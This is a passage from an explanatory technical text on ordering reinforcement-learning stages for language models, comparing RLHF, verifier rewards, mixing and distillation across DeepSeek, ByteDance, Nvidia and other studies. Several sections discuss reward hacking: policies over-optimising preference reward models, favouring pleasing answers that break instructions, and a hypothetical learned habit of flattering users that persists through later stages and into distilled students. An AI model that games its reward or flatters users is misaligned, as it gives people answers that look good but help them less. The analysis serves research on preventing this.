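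A length limit is in effect part of the reward, because developers have to decide what an unfinished answer earns. Wang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade models on mathematics with limits of 24,000, 32,000 and finally 40,000 tokens. At first, 30 to 50 percent of answers ran past the 24,000-token limit. Giving them all zero would have punished long reasoning on hard problems, so the researchers left them out of the update, and the share of unfinished answers fell to about 15 percent within 100 steps. At 32,000 tokens, unfinished answers earned zero, which taught the policy to fit its reasoning to the limit. The extension to 40,000 tokens raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems from about 30 percent to about 40 percent.

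Some stages exist for practical reasons that have little to do with reward quality. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, while testing a batch of code took Wang and colleagues about seven minutes even after they had sped it up. In a mixed batch, the quick tasks wait for the slow ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes another Nvidia model, gives this delay as the reason for training on software engineering separately. That model trained first on all its other verifiable tasks together, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF.

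### An idealised case where order makes no difference

Suppose that a policy trains under reward $r_1$ and then under $r_2$, that both stages have a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, and that the second stage takes the first stage's policy as its reference model. If each stage reaches its optimum, applying the closed-form solution twice gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}.$$

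Swapping the order of the rewards does not change the final model. For example, suppose the original model keeps to a word limit in half of its answers. A reward model scores answers over the limit one point higher than answers within it, and a verifier does the reverse. With $\beta = 0.5$, RLHF lowers the share of answers within the limit from 50 to 12 percent, and training with the verifier then brings it back to 50. In the opposite order, the share rises to 88 percent and then returns to 50.

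Real training differs from this in at least three ways that can make order matter. A policy learns only from responses it samples, so if one stage makes a kind of answer very rare, the policy may never sample it in the next stage. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from text like the reward model's training data, so it can help at one point in training and do harm at another. Since all domains share the same weights, a stage can also change the answers to prompts it never uses.

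### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards at the end

DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards.
3. Sample answers from the resulting policy, keep the correct and readable ones, and fine-tune the pretrained model again on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
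4. Run another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, adding general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400.

Because of the third step, the second round of reinforcement learning started from a model trained on a filtered sample of the earlier policy's answers, not from the first round's weights. Any bad behaviour that the filter caught therefore did not carry over.

DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking. In one run against its helpfulness reward model, reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The loss of programming ability is real, since tests decide whether a contest solution works. But Codeforces does not measure helpfulness, which the reward model was meant to judge. The same pattern would appear if the policy's general answers were improving while its programming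 suffered from lack of practice. To establish over-optimisation of the helpfulness reward, people or an independent judge would have to compare the policy's answers to general prompts early and late in the run.

The table gives R1's scores after each of the four steps. Codeforces results are ratings, and the others are percentages.

| Benchmark | First fine-tuning | First reinforcement learning | Second fine-tuning | Second reinforcement learning |
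|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The last round raised AlpacaEval 2.0 by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers on both benchmarks. The training reward was also closely related to ArenaHard, because DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 labelled using ArenaHard's prompt format. If GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 both favour some style of answer, learning that style would raise the scores without making the answers more useful. DeepSeek did guard against the most obvious bias by keeping preferred and rejected answers similar in length.

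Human votes also make it unlikely that R1's high benchmark scores came from hacking alone. Shortly after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. But people voted on the finished model, so their votes don't measure how much the last round contributed.

The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the same round, although it had fallen in the hacking run. The round included reasoning tasks throughout and used the preference rewards for only 400 steps. Either choice could have protected programming skill. DeepSeek gives no scores for other cut-offs, so 400 may be far from the best choice.

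### ByteDance: code, then mathematics, then everything

Shen and colleagues began with code prompts alone, added mathematics gradually and then moved to the full mix of domains. They started with code because unit tests are harder to exploit than the generative reward model that scored mathematics. In their first run, the weakest rewards had stopped helping earliest, so they also expected the tasks that used those rewards to peak before hacking set in.

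If a reward improves a policy for a fixed number of steps, a developer can introduce it that many steps before the run ends. Preference rewards had peaked after about 2,100 steps and rewards based on known answers after about 2,800. In a run of 4,000 steps, the known-answer tasks would then start at step 1,200 and the preference tasks at step 1,900. This is only an illustration, and ByteDance did not set its schedule this way. A policy that has already become better at code may also find the flaws in a preference reward sooner.

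Emphasising code and mathematics early improved the 25-billion-parameter policy's overall score, and its coding performance passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. Some of that head start is expected, because a policy that trains only on code at first has seen many more code prompts than the baseline by step 1,000. The head start is weak evidence about whether the order produces a better final policy.

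For the 150-billion-parameter policy, the team compared a run that used only Pre-PPO, its prompt filter, with one that added the early emphasis:

| Test | Pre-PPO alone | With code and mathematics first |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Instruction following | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Tasks unlike the training data | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| Overall | 35.1 | 35.4 |

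The gains of 1.2 points in coding and 1.1 in science and mathematics are clear, but the overall gain is only 0.3, which Shen and colleagues call marginal. If the schedule had prevented much hacking of the preference rewards, we would expect larger gains on tasks such as creative writing, but the table has no separate score for them. Raters preferred the final model's creative writing to the baseline's by 2.5 points ($p = 0.09$), but that model also used the prompt filter, so the gain may not come from the schedule alone. They also noticed more problems with how its code was displayed, which unit tests cannot detect.

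The ablation compares training with and without an emphasis on code and mathematics. It doesn't include a run that starts with general prompts and finishes with code, so the gains could come from giving code and mathematics more weight at any point in training. That run would also have tested Shen and colleagues' theory that fine distinctions should come before coarse ones.

### Nemotron-Cascade: RLHF first

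Wang and colleagues started with about 800 steps of RLHF, then trained in separate stages for instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The table shows their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from open-source software, with tests to check whether a fix works.

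| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Competitive programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software engineering | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

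RLHF accounts for 10.6 of the 14.7 points gained on LiveCodeBench, even though its prompts contained no programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning. They had found that small fine-tuned models hit a 32,000-token limit before reaching an answer in 15 to 20 percent of attempts at AIME problems. RLHF used a limit of 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave a low score to reasoning that was unfinished at that point. RLHF therefore trained the policy to be brief as well as helpful, and a verifier with the same length limit might have brought much of the same benefit.

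However, preference training can improve reasoning without this effect. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter pretrained model with PPO on 5,000 chat prompts, using a reward model that was never given a correct answer. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 71.6 to 79.2 percent, compared with 79.8 percent after training on mathematics prompts with a verifier. Most of the improvement from chat training came from better reasoning, as the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent, while the share with only formatting errors fell from 1.8 to 0.8 percent.

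Chat training also raised the score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, from 58.5 to 82.3 percent, and training with the mathematics verifier instead raised it to 82.9 percent. Since the two rewards improved code about equally, both probably drew out abilities the pretrained model already had. Each run sampled about 61,000 responses, less than a tenth of the number in Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage. The runs are evidence for starting with RLHF, but not for continuing it for 800 steps.

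The same stage lowered the Nemotron model's IFEval score by 20.8 points. Of all the changes in the table, this looks most like over-optimisation, because the reward model gave higher scores to pleasing answers that broke the instructions. However, we can't tell from end-of-stage scores whether instruction following improved before it declined, or whether 200 steps would have done less damage. The next stage, which used the combined reward from the verifier and reward model, more than reversed the IFEval loss and lost only 3.6 of the 18.2 points that RLHF had gained on ArenaHard.

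The last stage is less verifiable than one might expect for programming. To avoid running thousands of programs, Wang and colleagues had a language model estimate how closely each proposed fix matched the one a human programmer had written. SWE-bench runs tests, so its results don't depend on this judge. The SWE-bench score rose by 5.2 points, so the learned reward was good enough for a stage of that length.

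### The reasons for this order and the alternatives tried

Wang and colleagues say they placed RLHF before mathematics because it makes the policy better at mathematics from the start and greatly reduces the number of steps that the mathematics stage needs. They also wanted to go from general tasks to specialised ones, so that general training would not overwrite specialised skills.

They tried several other orders:

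- In an early study, mathematics and code came first, followed by RLHF and instruction following. The team dropped this order after seeing the benefits of starting mathematics from an RLHF-trained model.
- They swapped RLHF and instruction following in the models that can answer with or without reasoning, and report "much worse results".
- They went straight from RLHF to mathematics, without the stage for instruction following, and got very similar results.

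They publish no scores for any of these, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were or whether each order was tuned equally carefully. The mathematics recipe also reached about 90 percent on AIME 2024 within 500 steps from five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints. If those checkpoints started at different levels, the starting point may affect the length of mathematics training more than the final score.

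The instruction-following stage comes before mathematics so that later stages can reverse the drop it causes in reasoning benchmark scores. Instruction-following training makes the policy's outputs less varied and shortens its reasoning, by about 20 percent on LiveCodeBench. Training on mathematics and code with a high sampling temperature then restores the variety.

### Why reinforcement learning might resist forgetting

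Training in stages makes sense only if the policy keeps what it learned earlier. In supervised fine-tuning, training on new examples often damages old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to it, for four reasons:

1. The policy writes its own training responses, so old behaviours keep appearing in them as long as they remain useful.
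2. The reward does not demand any particular text. An update makes good answers more likely, and knowledge that still helps to earn reward survives.
3. Rewards in different domains have much in common. Less rambling and fewer invented facts help in all of them.
4. The team kept the domains' prompts as distinct as possible and moved from general to specialised tasks.

The first argument covers only behaviours that the new prompts bring out. A policy training on mathematics does not write apologies, poems or travel advice, so its old way of writing them never appears in training. It survives if the updates happen not to change it. Wang and colleagues qualify the third argument themselves, noting that forgetting can still happen when two rewards conflict sharply, particularly if their prompts are similar.

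The results fit this well. Over the last three stages, ArenaHard went from 86.3 to 85.8 and IFEval from 83.3 to 83.7, although none of them trained on the skills these benchmarks test. The only steep fall, on IFEval, came from RLHF, where the rewards did conflict and some prompts were similar.

If later stages preserve old behaviour that does not lower their reward, they probably preserve old exploits too. For example, RLHF might teach a policy to flatter the user. A mathematics verifier gives a correct solution the same reward whether or not it opens with a compliment, so training on that reward would not discourage the habit. When RLHF comes first, resistance to forgetting therefore makes it more important to stop RLHF before the policy learns such exploits.

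### Nvidia's change of order

For its next model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the same group moved instruction following to the start. The second stage is short and mixes science questions, tool use and structured output. The remaining stages are, in order, distillation, RLHF, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. According to the paper, the best order depends on the model's behaviour.

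The order of the stages changed because their side effects changed. Training on instructions lowered ArenaHard scores, while RLHF with the new generative reward model had a negligible effect on instruction following, so it made sense to train on instructions first and use RLHF to repair the ArenaHard scores afterwards. The same order had given "much worse results" in the earlier project, where RLHF used a Bradley–Terry reward model. The RLHF stage was also much gentler, with about 30 steps instead of 800 and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.03, where the earlier model had no KL penalty.

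RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following only under the right settings. When the team ran RLHF both with and without written reasoning, instruction following fell so far that the gains from the earlier stage "cannot be fully recovered". The final recipe therefore uses RLHF only with written reasoning turned on.

The paper also qualifies the argument about forgetting. With more training environments, scores in different domains drifted noticeably from stage to stage. Some stages with verifiers made reasoning shorter and hurt mathematics, and RLHF could cost some instruction following. To repair this, the team added a stage of distillation, in which the policy learns from earlier versions of itself. It works as follows:

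1. Choose a teacher for each domain from the checkpoints saved so far.
2. Have the current policy answer prompts from all the domains.
3. For each token $y_t$, with $s_t$ standing for the prompt and the text so far, compute the advantage

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

4. Update the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

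In distillation, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.25, the advantage is +0.69. The advantage shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the teacher, so the policy isn't rewarded for going further, whereas a reward model keeps rewarding more of whatever it scores highly. Distillation also lets a developer stop training in each domain at its own best point and combine the results, which isn't possible with a single stopping point for the whole run. But the policy also picks up the teacher's flaws, including any ways the teacher learned to exploit its reward model.

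The mathematics teacher was the model from before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reinforcement learning stages before distillation had not improved mathematics. In a mathematics-only test, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 percent, returning the policy to its teacher's level. On ArenaHard, 52 steps of distillation raised the hard-prompts score by 14 points, to 85.5, and the creative writing score by about 30, to 71.0. RLHF from the same checkpoint took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. This comparison somewhat favours distillation because it does not count the RLHF that produced the teacher.

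### Reconciling the two orders

The projects differ in much more than the order of their training stages. The table compares how they used preference rewards. The number of responses is the number of steps times the number of responses sampled per step, and for R1 it includes answers to reasoning tasks.

| Model | Position of preference rewards | Steps | Responses | Policy parameters | Reward-model parameters |
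|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 400 | 205,000 | 671 billion | 671 billion |
| Nemotron-Cascade | First | 800 | 819,000 | 8 or 14 billion | 72 billion |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | In the middle | 30 | 61,000 | 30 billion | 235 billion |

The size of the reward model is one possible explanation. Wang and colleagues needed extra measures to keep RLHF stable with a 7-billion-parameter reward model but not with one of 72 billion. Size alone can't explain why DeepSeek had trouble, because its helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1 and was far larger than Nvidia's. Size relative to the policy fits better, since Nvidia's reward models were five to nine times as large as the policies they trained, while DeepSeek's was the same size as its policy. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, making the policy five times larger hardly changed the point where gold reward peaked,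 so relative size may not matter much. The labels also differed, as a language model supplied all of those for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward, while people supplied more than half of Nvidia's.

Wang and colleagues kept mathematics and competitive programming out of RLHF. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's preference data also contained no reasoning questions, so the choice of prompts does not distinguish the projects. Programming still got worse in DeepSeek's hacking run. Keeping a domain out of RLHF prevents the policy from being trained on bad scores for that domain's prompts, but changes to the shared weights can still affect it.

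The state of the policy when RLHF begins is a more promising explanation. Nemotron-Cascade's fine-tuned model rambled, and no reinforcement learning had yet improved its reasoning, so it had a lot to gain from any reward for clear and complete answers. Yin and colleagues started from an even rougher model and saw gains everywhere. R1 had already been through extensive reasoning training when the preference reward was added, so that reward had less room to improve its programming and could do more damage to it. This remains a guess, since DeepSeek doesn't say which checkpoint its hacking run started from, and neither company has published runs comparing the same reward model early and late in training.

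The order also affects which damage from RLHF can be repaired. When RLHF comes first, later stages can repair the skills that their verifiers check, as happened with IFEval, but not qualities that only the preference reward was meant to improve. Nemotron-Cascade's ArenaHard score, for example, never returned to 89.9. When RLHF comes last, no later stage can repair the damage, so the developer has to keep RLHF short or train on verifiable tasks alongside it, and R1 did both in its last 400 steps.

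In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with repeated rounds of RLHF, policies that had over-optimised badly did not recover when training continued with a better reward model, apparently because their answers had become too uniform. A developer who starts with RLHF should therefore check that the policy's answers are still varied before moving to the next stage, and keep an earlier checkpoint to return to.

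## Multi-stage and single-stage training compared

DeepSeek, ByteDance and Nvidia all trained in stages, but their projects differ too much to show whether a single mixed run would have done as well. Several studies from 2026 trained the same starting model both ways. All found that a badly chosen order hurts performance, but their results differ on whether a well-chosen order beats mixing. None of them measures over-optimisation directly.

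### What a fair test needs

A comparison of two schedules is fair if it meets these conditions:

1. Both start from the same model and use the same prompts and rewards.
2. Both use the same total compute and the same number of responses in each domain.
3. The same rule picks the final checkpoint. A sequential run that keeps the best checkpoint of every stage gets some early stopping, while a mixed run that keeps its last checkpoint gets none.
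4. The sequential side includes several orders, because any single order may be unusually good or bad.
5. Each schedule runs with several random seeds.
6. The measure of quality played no part in the reward.

As with checkpoints, the best score among several orders is partly luck. If six orders are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The average score across orders therefore matters as well as the best one, particularly when there is only one mixed run to compare them with.

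Even in a fair comparison, a policy's chat answers can be worse under one schedule for reasons other than over-optimisation. If they got worse during a later mathematics stage, when nothing was maximising the chat reward, the policy has forgotten some of what it learned. If they never became as good as those of a policy trained on chat alone, the other domains interfered. If they would catch up with more steps, the schedule only slowed learning. Over-optimisation means that quality falls while the chat reward is still rising, so detecting it requires measuring both throughout training. When a verifier provides the reward and a benchmark checks answers in the same way, the two measurements are nearly the same.

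### Six orders against one mixed run

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried training on three domains in every order. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 problems per domain. Each domain took 15 passes through its problems, or about 290 updates. The table gives percentage scores for mathematics, science and logic. The logic problems are puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

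| Schedule | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone (three models) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
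| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The best order beat the worst by almost 14 points. Every order with mathematics before science did better than every order with science first, and the same was true when the researchers replaced logic with a collection of other puzzles. With those puzzles, the orders scored between 41.4 and 47.0, and mixed training scored 47.7.

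Mixed training thus had the highest average in both sets. Its lead over the best order was 2.0 points in the first set and 0.6 in the second, which could be chance. Its lead over the average order, which is more useful to a developer who doesn't know the best order in advance, was 8.1 and 3.3 points. In mathematics, however, the best sequence beat mixed training by about 3 points in each set.

The logic-only model scored 88.1 percent in the final evaluation but 97.7 percent in the evaluations logged during training, so mixing may not have improved on it. Training on mathematics after science lowered the science score from 38.3 to 25.4 percent, roughly what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, but this drop may be due partly to answer format. The pretrained model started at about 10 percent, far below guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could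 read. A mathematics stage could bring back some of that problem without removing any scientific knowledge.

### Adding a learned chat reward

All the rewards in those runs came from known answers. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* compares sequential and mixed training on two domains, one of which used a reward model. Researchers at Baidu and the University of Alberta trained two models on mathematics with a verifier and on chat with Skywork-Reward-V2, which was also the reward model in the last stage of *Rufus-Air*. The sequential runs made two passes through each domain's prompts, and the mixed run made two passes through the combined set with the same batch size, so both made the same number of updates.

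| Starting model | Schedule | Mathematics | Chat | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| | Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Mixed with modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
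| | Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Mixed with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

(Chat averages can fall below zero because one of the three chat benchmarks allows negative scores.)

For both models, plain mixing scored between the two training orders on the overall average, but the better order differed between the models. The researchers recommend chat before mathematics, which worked for Qwen but ruined Llama's chat answers. They also describe mixed runs as generally better at chat and worse at mathematics than sequential ones. That description covers Qwen runs with several mixing ratios, and the table does not support it for the equal mix. Qwen's mixed run scored lowest in both domains, and Llama's fell between the two orders in both.

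The researchers argue for training on chat first because of its effect on entropy. Chat training made Qwen's outputs more varied, while mathematics training made them less varied. The policy trained on mathematics first ended 9.6 points below a chat-only model on chat, while the one trained on chat first ended only 1.3 points below a mathematics-only model on mathematics. The researchers call this rigidity, meaning that an earlier stage limits what a later one can teach. Rigidity differs from forgetting, so a developer who checks only for lost skills will miss it.

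The chat scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. Qwen's mixed run scored higher than the chat-first run on WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users (47.1 to 36.0), but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (26.2 to 46.8). Because results vary this much between benchmarks, an average of three chat benchmarks is an unreliable measure of true quality.

When the researchers doubled the number of steps, the chat-first run got worse in both domains and the mathematics-first run improved. The decline in chat could have come from over-optimisation in the longer chat stage or from more forgetting in the longer mathematics stage, and comparing final scores isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

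Modular gradient surgery is the researchers' remedy for interference in mixed runs. If the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two domains have a negative inner product, the program replaces the first by

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j,$$

which removes the part that points against the other domain, and does the same for the second. An older version treats the whole network as one vector. The modular version makes the check separately in each attention layer, feed-forward layer and so on, because two domains may conflict in one part of the network and agree in another. It raised the overall average by more than 4 points over plain mixing for both models, although on Llama the older version did practically as well, at 30.1. A mixed run can therefore overtake both orders once something reduces the interference, so results for plain mixing don't settle what mixing can do.

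### How a later stage damages an earlier skill

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, looked for where in the network this damage happens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and compared the result with joint training on all four.

In sequential training, the mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Three quarters of the loss came during question answering, whose questions have known answers, so over-optimisation of a preference reward can't explain that part. Joint training scored 64.8 in mathematics and had a higher average over the four domains, 65.6 against 64.3. Sequential training scored about 2 points higher on code.

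Conflicting gradients don't explain the loss either, at least not across the network as a whole. The mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed nearly at right angles throughout joint training. Ding and colleagues offer another account. If the later stage moves the weights by $\delta$, the loss on the earlier domain changes by

$$\Delta L = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top \bar{H}\, \delta,$$

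where $g$ is the earlier domain's gradient at the start of the move and $\bar{H}$ is a weighted average of the loss's curvature along the way. When a stage has converged, $g$ is close to zero and the first term is small. The second can still be large if the later stage happens to move the weights in a direction where the earlier loss curves steeply. A small update can then do a lot of harm without ever opposing the earlier gradient.

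The researchers then identified which neurons changed during training on each domain and which were most active in it. When they compared the 10 percent of neurons in each layer that had changed most, any two domains shared less than 19 percent of their combined set. The most active neurons overlapped much more, with mathematics and question answering sharing 51.5 percent. Training on question answering therefore seems to change neurons that are active in mathematics but that mathematics training had hardly changed. Creative writing shared the fewest active neurons with the other domains.

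To test this, they undid the changes from question-answering training in selected parts of the network, without any further training. Reversing 9.8 percent of the units recovered 57 percent of the lost mathematics accuracy and lowered question-answering performance by 0.13 points. When they reversed only 1.3 percent, a careful selection recovered 20 percent of the lost accuracy and a random one recovered none. The curvature measurements support the account less consistently. At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature of the mathematics objective was at least four times as large along the selected direction as along random ones, but by the end of the question-answering stage the measured curvature was negative.

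A short extra stage of mathematics training at the end brought the mathematics score back to 66.0 and changed the other domains by less than a point. The average rose to 66.4, the highest of any schedule, though each result comes from a single run. Wolf and colleagues' badly over-optimised policies did not recover with further training, so quick recovery is a sign that a skill was lost through forgetting rather than over-optimisation.

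### When a sequence clearly wins

The largest advantage for multi-stage training comes from a narrow planning task. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the steps of a job such as cooking a dish, with each step's duration and prerequisites, and asked for the shortest total time. They wrote every problem both in ordinary language and as a graph, where the answer is the length of the longest path. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary-language problems, which were the study's main target.

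| Schedule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on language | 78.2% |
| 80 steps on language | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on language | 53.8% |
| 40 steps on language, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |
| 40 steps on both together | 38.2% |

The mixed run made half as many updates, so the comparison of 78.2 with 38.2 percent is less decisive than it looks. Lin and colleagues describe the training budget as equal, which presumably means that each mixed step used twice as much data. Making fewer, larger updates is a disadvantage in such short runs. Still, the mixed run also did worse than 40 steps of training on language alone, so adding graphs at the same time seems to have hurt performance.

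This measures how well one stage prepares the policy for another, but it favours schedules that end on language because it leaves out how well the policy still solves graph problems. The comparison with 80 steps on language is fairer, and in it the graph stage added 8.4 points, a statistically significant difference on 225 test problems.

A first stage works well only if the policy can master it. The model learned graph problems much faster than language problems. The researchers also put the same problems into Python code, which the model learned slowly. Training for 40 steps on code and then 40 on language reached only 38.2 percent, well below 40 steps on language alone. A code stage raised accuracy on mathematics from 38.5 to 43.5 percent and made no difference on physics, but with 200 test questions in each subject, both results are weak evidence.

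### Overlapping the stages

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by combining reinforcement learning with the earlier stages of training. Its baseline has three separate stages: pretraining, midtraining (further training on selected text and worked solutions) and reinforcement learning on one kind of task. In unified training, the three overlap, and their proportions change over the run.

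This is possible because one form of reinforcement learning amounts to supervised training on the policy's own correct answers. If $p(x)$ is the policy's probability of answering prompt $x$ correctly, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \text{average of } \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \text{ over the policy's correct answers } y.$$

Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the pass rate, and wrong answers get zero. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one counts four times. The trainer can then draw these answers and ordinary text from the same pool and use one loss for both.

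The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch and tested it on reasoning puzzles. After the same number of reinforcement learning updates, the best unified runs were more accurate than the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any seen in training. When they counted all the compute, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets and unified training at larger ones. They compared the best of six staged configurations with the best of a larger set of unified ones, so chance slightly favours unified training.

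In a second experiment, Song and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics while mixing in up to 5 percent midtraining text. Mathematics accuracy hardly changed, but the model's predictions of held-out text improved, whereas staged training made them worse. Coding accuracy fell as the share of text rose. No KL penalty they tried matched this combination of mathematics accuracy and text prediction, and the strongest penalty greatly reduced mathematics accuracy. The text preserves general ability without holding the policy close to its old answers on mathematics. When they then trained all the models on code, those trained with mixed-in text were more accurate on both coding benchmarks, so mixing may also reduce the rigidity seen in the Baidu experiments.

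These results concern what the policy retains. The experiments used verifiable rewards and one task at a time, so they can't show whether the added text would keep a policy from exploiting a reward model.

### What developers do

Most developers combine stages with mixing. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* argues that training on domains one after another erodes earlier gains, and that training on agent tasks alone risks losing general reasoning and knowledge. MiniMax's answer was to mix all its domains within every stage. From stage to stage, the company changed three settings:

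- the proportions, from mostly reasoning and general tasks to more coding and agent tasks
- the maximum context length, separately for each domain
- the difficulty of the tasks, from a broad range to mainly hard ones

MiniMax's account of this strategy includes no scores for a sequential run, so it is more a report of experience than evidence. ByteDance did compare its staged schedule with mixing from the start, and the staged schedule scored only 0.3 points higher overall. Nemotron-Cascade reports scores for each stage but none for a mixed run.

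Nvidia combined several domains in one stage of its next model's training for practical reasons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that the team trained on science questions, tool use and structured output together for about 70 steps because blending them did not lower any benchmark score. Responses in these domains also took similar times to generate and check, so no domain delayed the others.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept most of the recipe for its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used to combine skills. It now trains separate specialists and distils them into one model.

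### Training specialists and combining them

Distillation from specialists avoids the choice between one order and one mixture. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune one model on examples from every domain.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train it there by reinforcement learning, with whatever reward and settings suit that domain. These copies are the specialists.
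3. Return to the fine-tuned model, now called the student, and have it answer prompts from all the domains.
4. Send each answer to the specialist for that domain, which computes how probable it finds every token.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The last step can use the same token-by-token advantage as Nvidia's distillation. Ma and colleagues also give a version that compares the student $\pi$ and the specialist $\pi_d$ on the $k$ tokens that the specialist finds most likely, at each position:

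$$\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \left[\pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_d(v)} - \pi(v) + \pi_d(v)\right].$$

Without the last two terms, the student could lower the loss by moving away from the specialist. Suppose the specialist gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. A student that matches them has a loss of zero. A student that halves both would get −0.31 from the logarithm term alone, which is lower than the loss for a perfect match. The last two terms add 0.45 and bring its loss to 0.14.

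Under a KL penalty, a policy's penalised reward falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the best policy. If a specialist has become that best policy in its domain, bringing the student closer to the specialist raises the student's penalised reward. In this idealised case, distillation has the same objective as reinforcement learning on that domain, but gives feedback on every token rather than only on the whole answer. As in Nvidia's version, the student also learns the specialist's exploits, which no other domain's reward discouraged because the specialist trained alone.

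The researchers compared the alternatives by starting each from the same fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters. The mathematics score in the table averages two AIME competitions, and the instruction-following score averages two benchmarks. The last column is the average share of the specialists' improvement that each method achieved.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gain |
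|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
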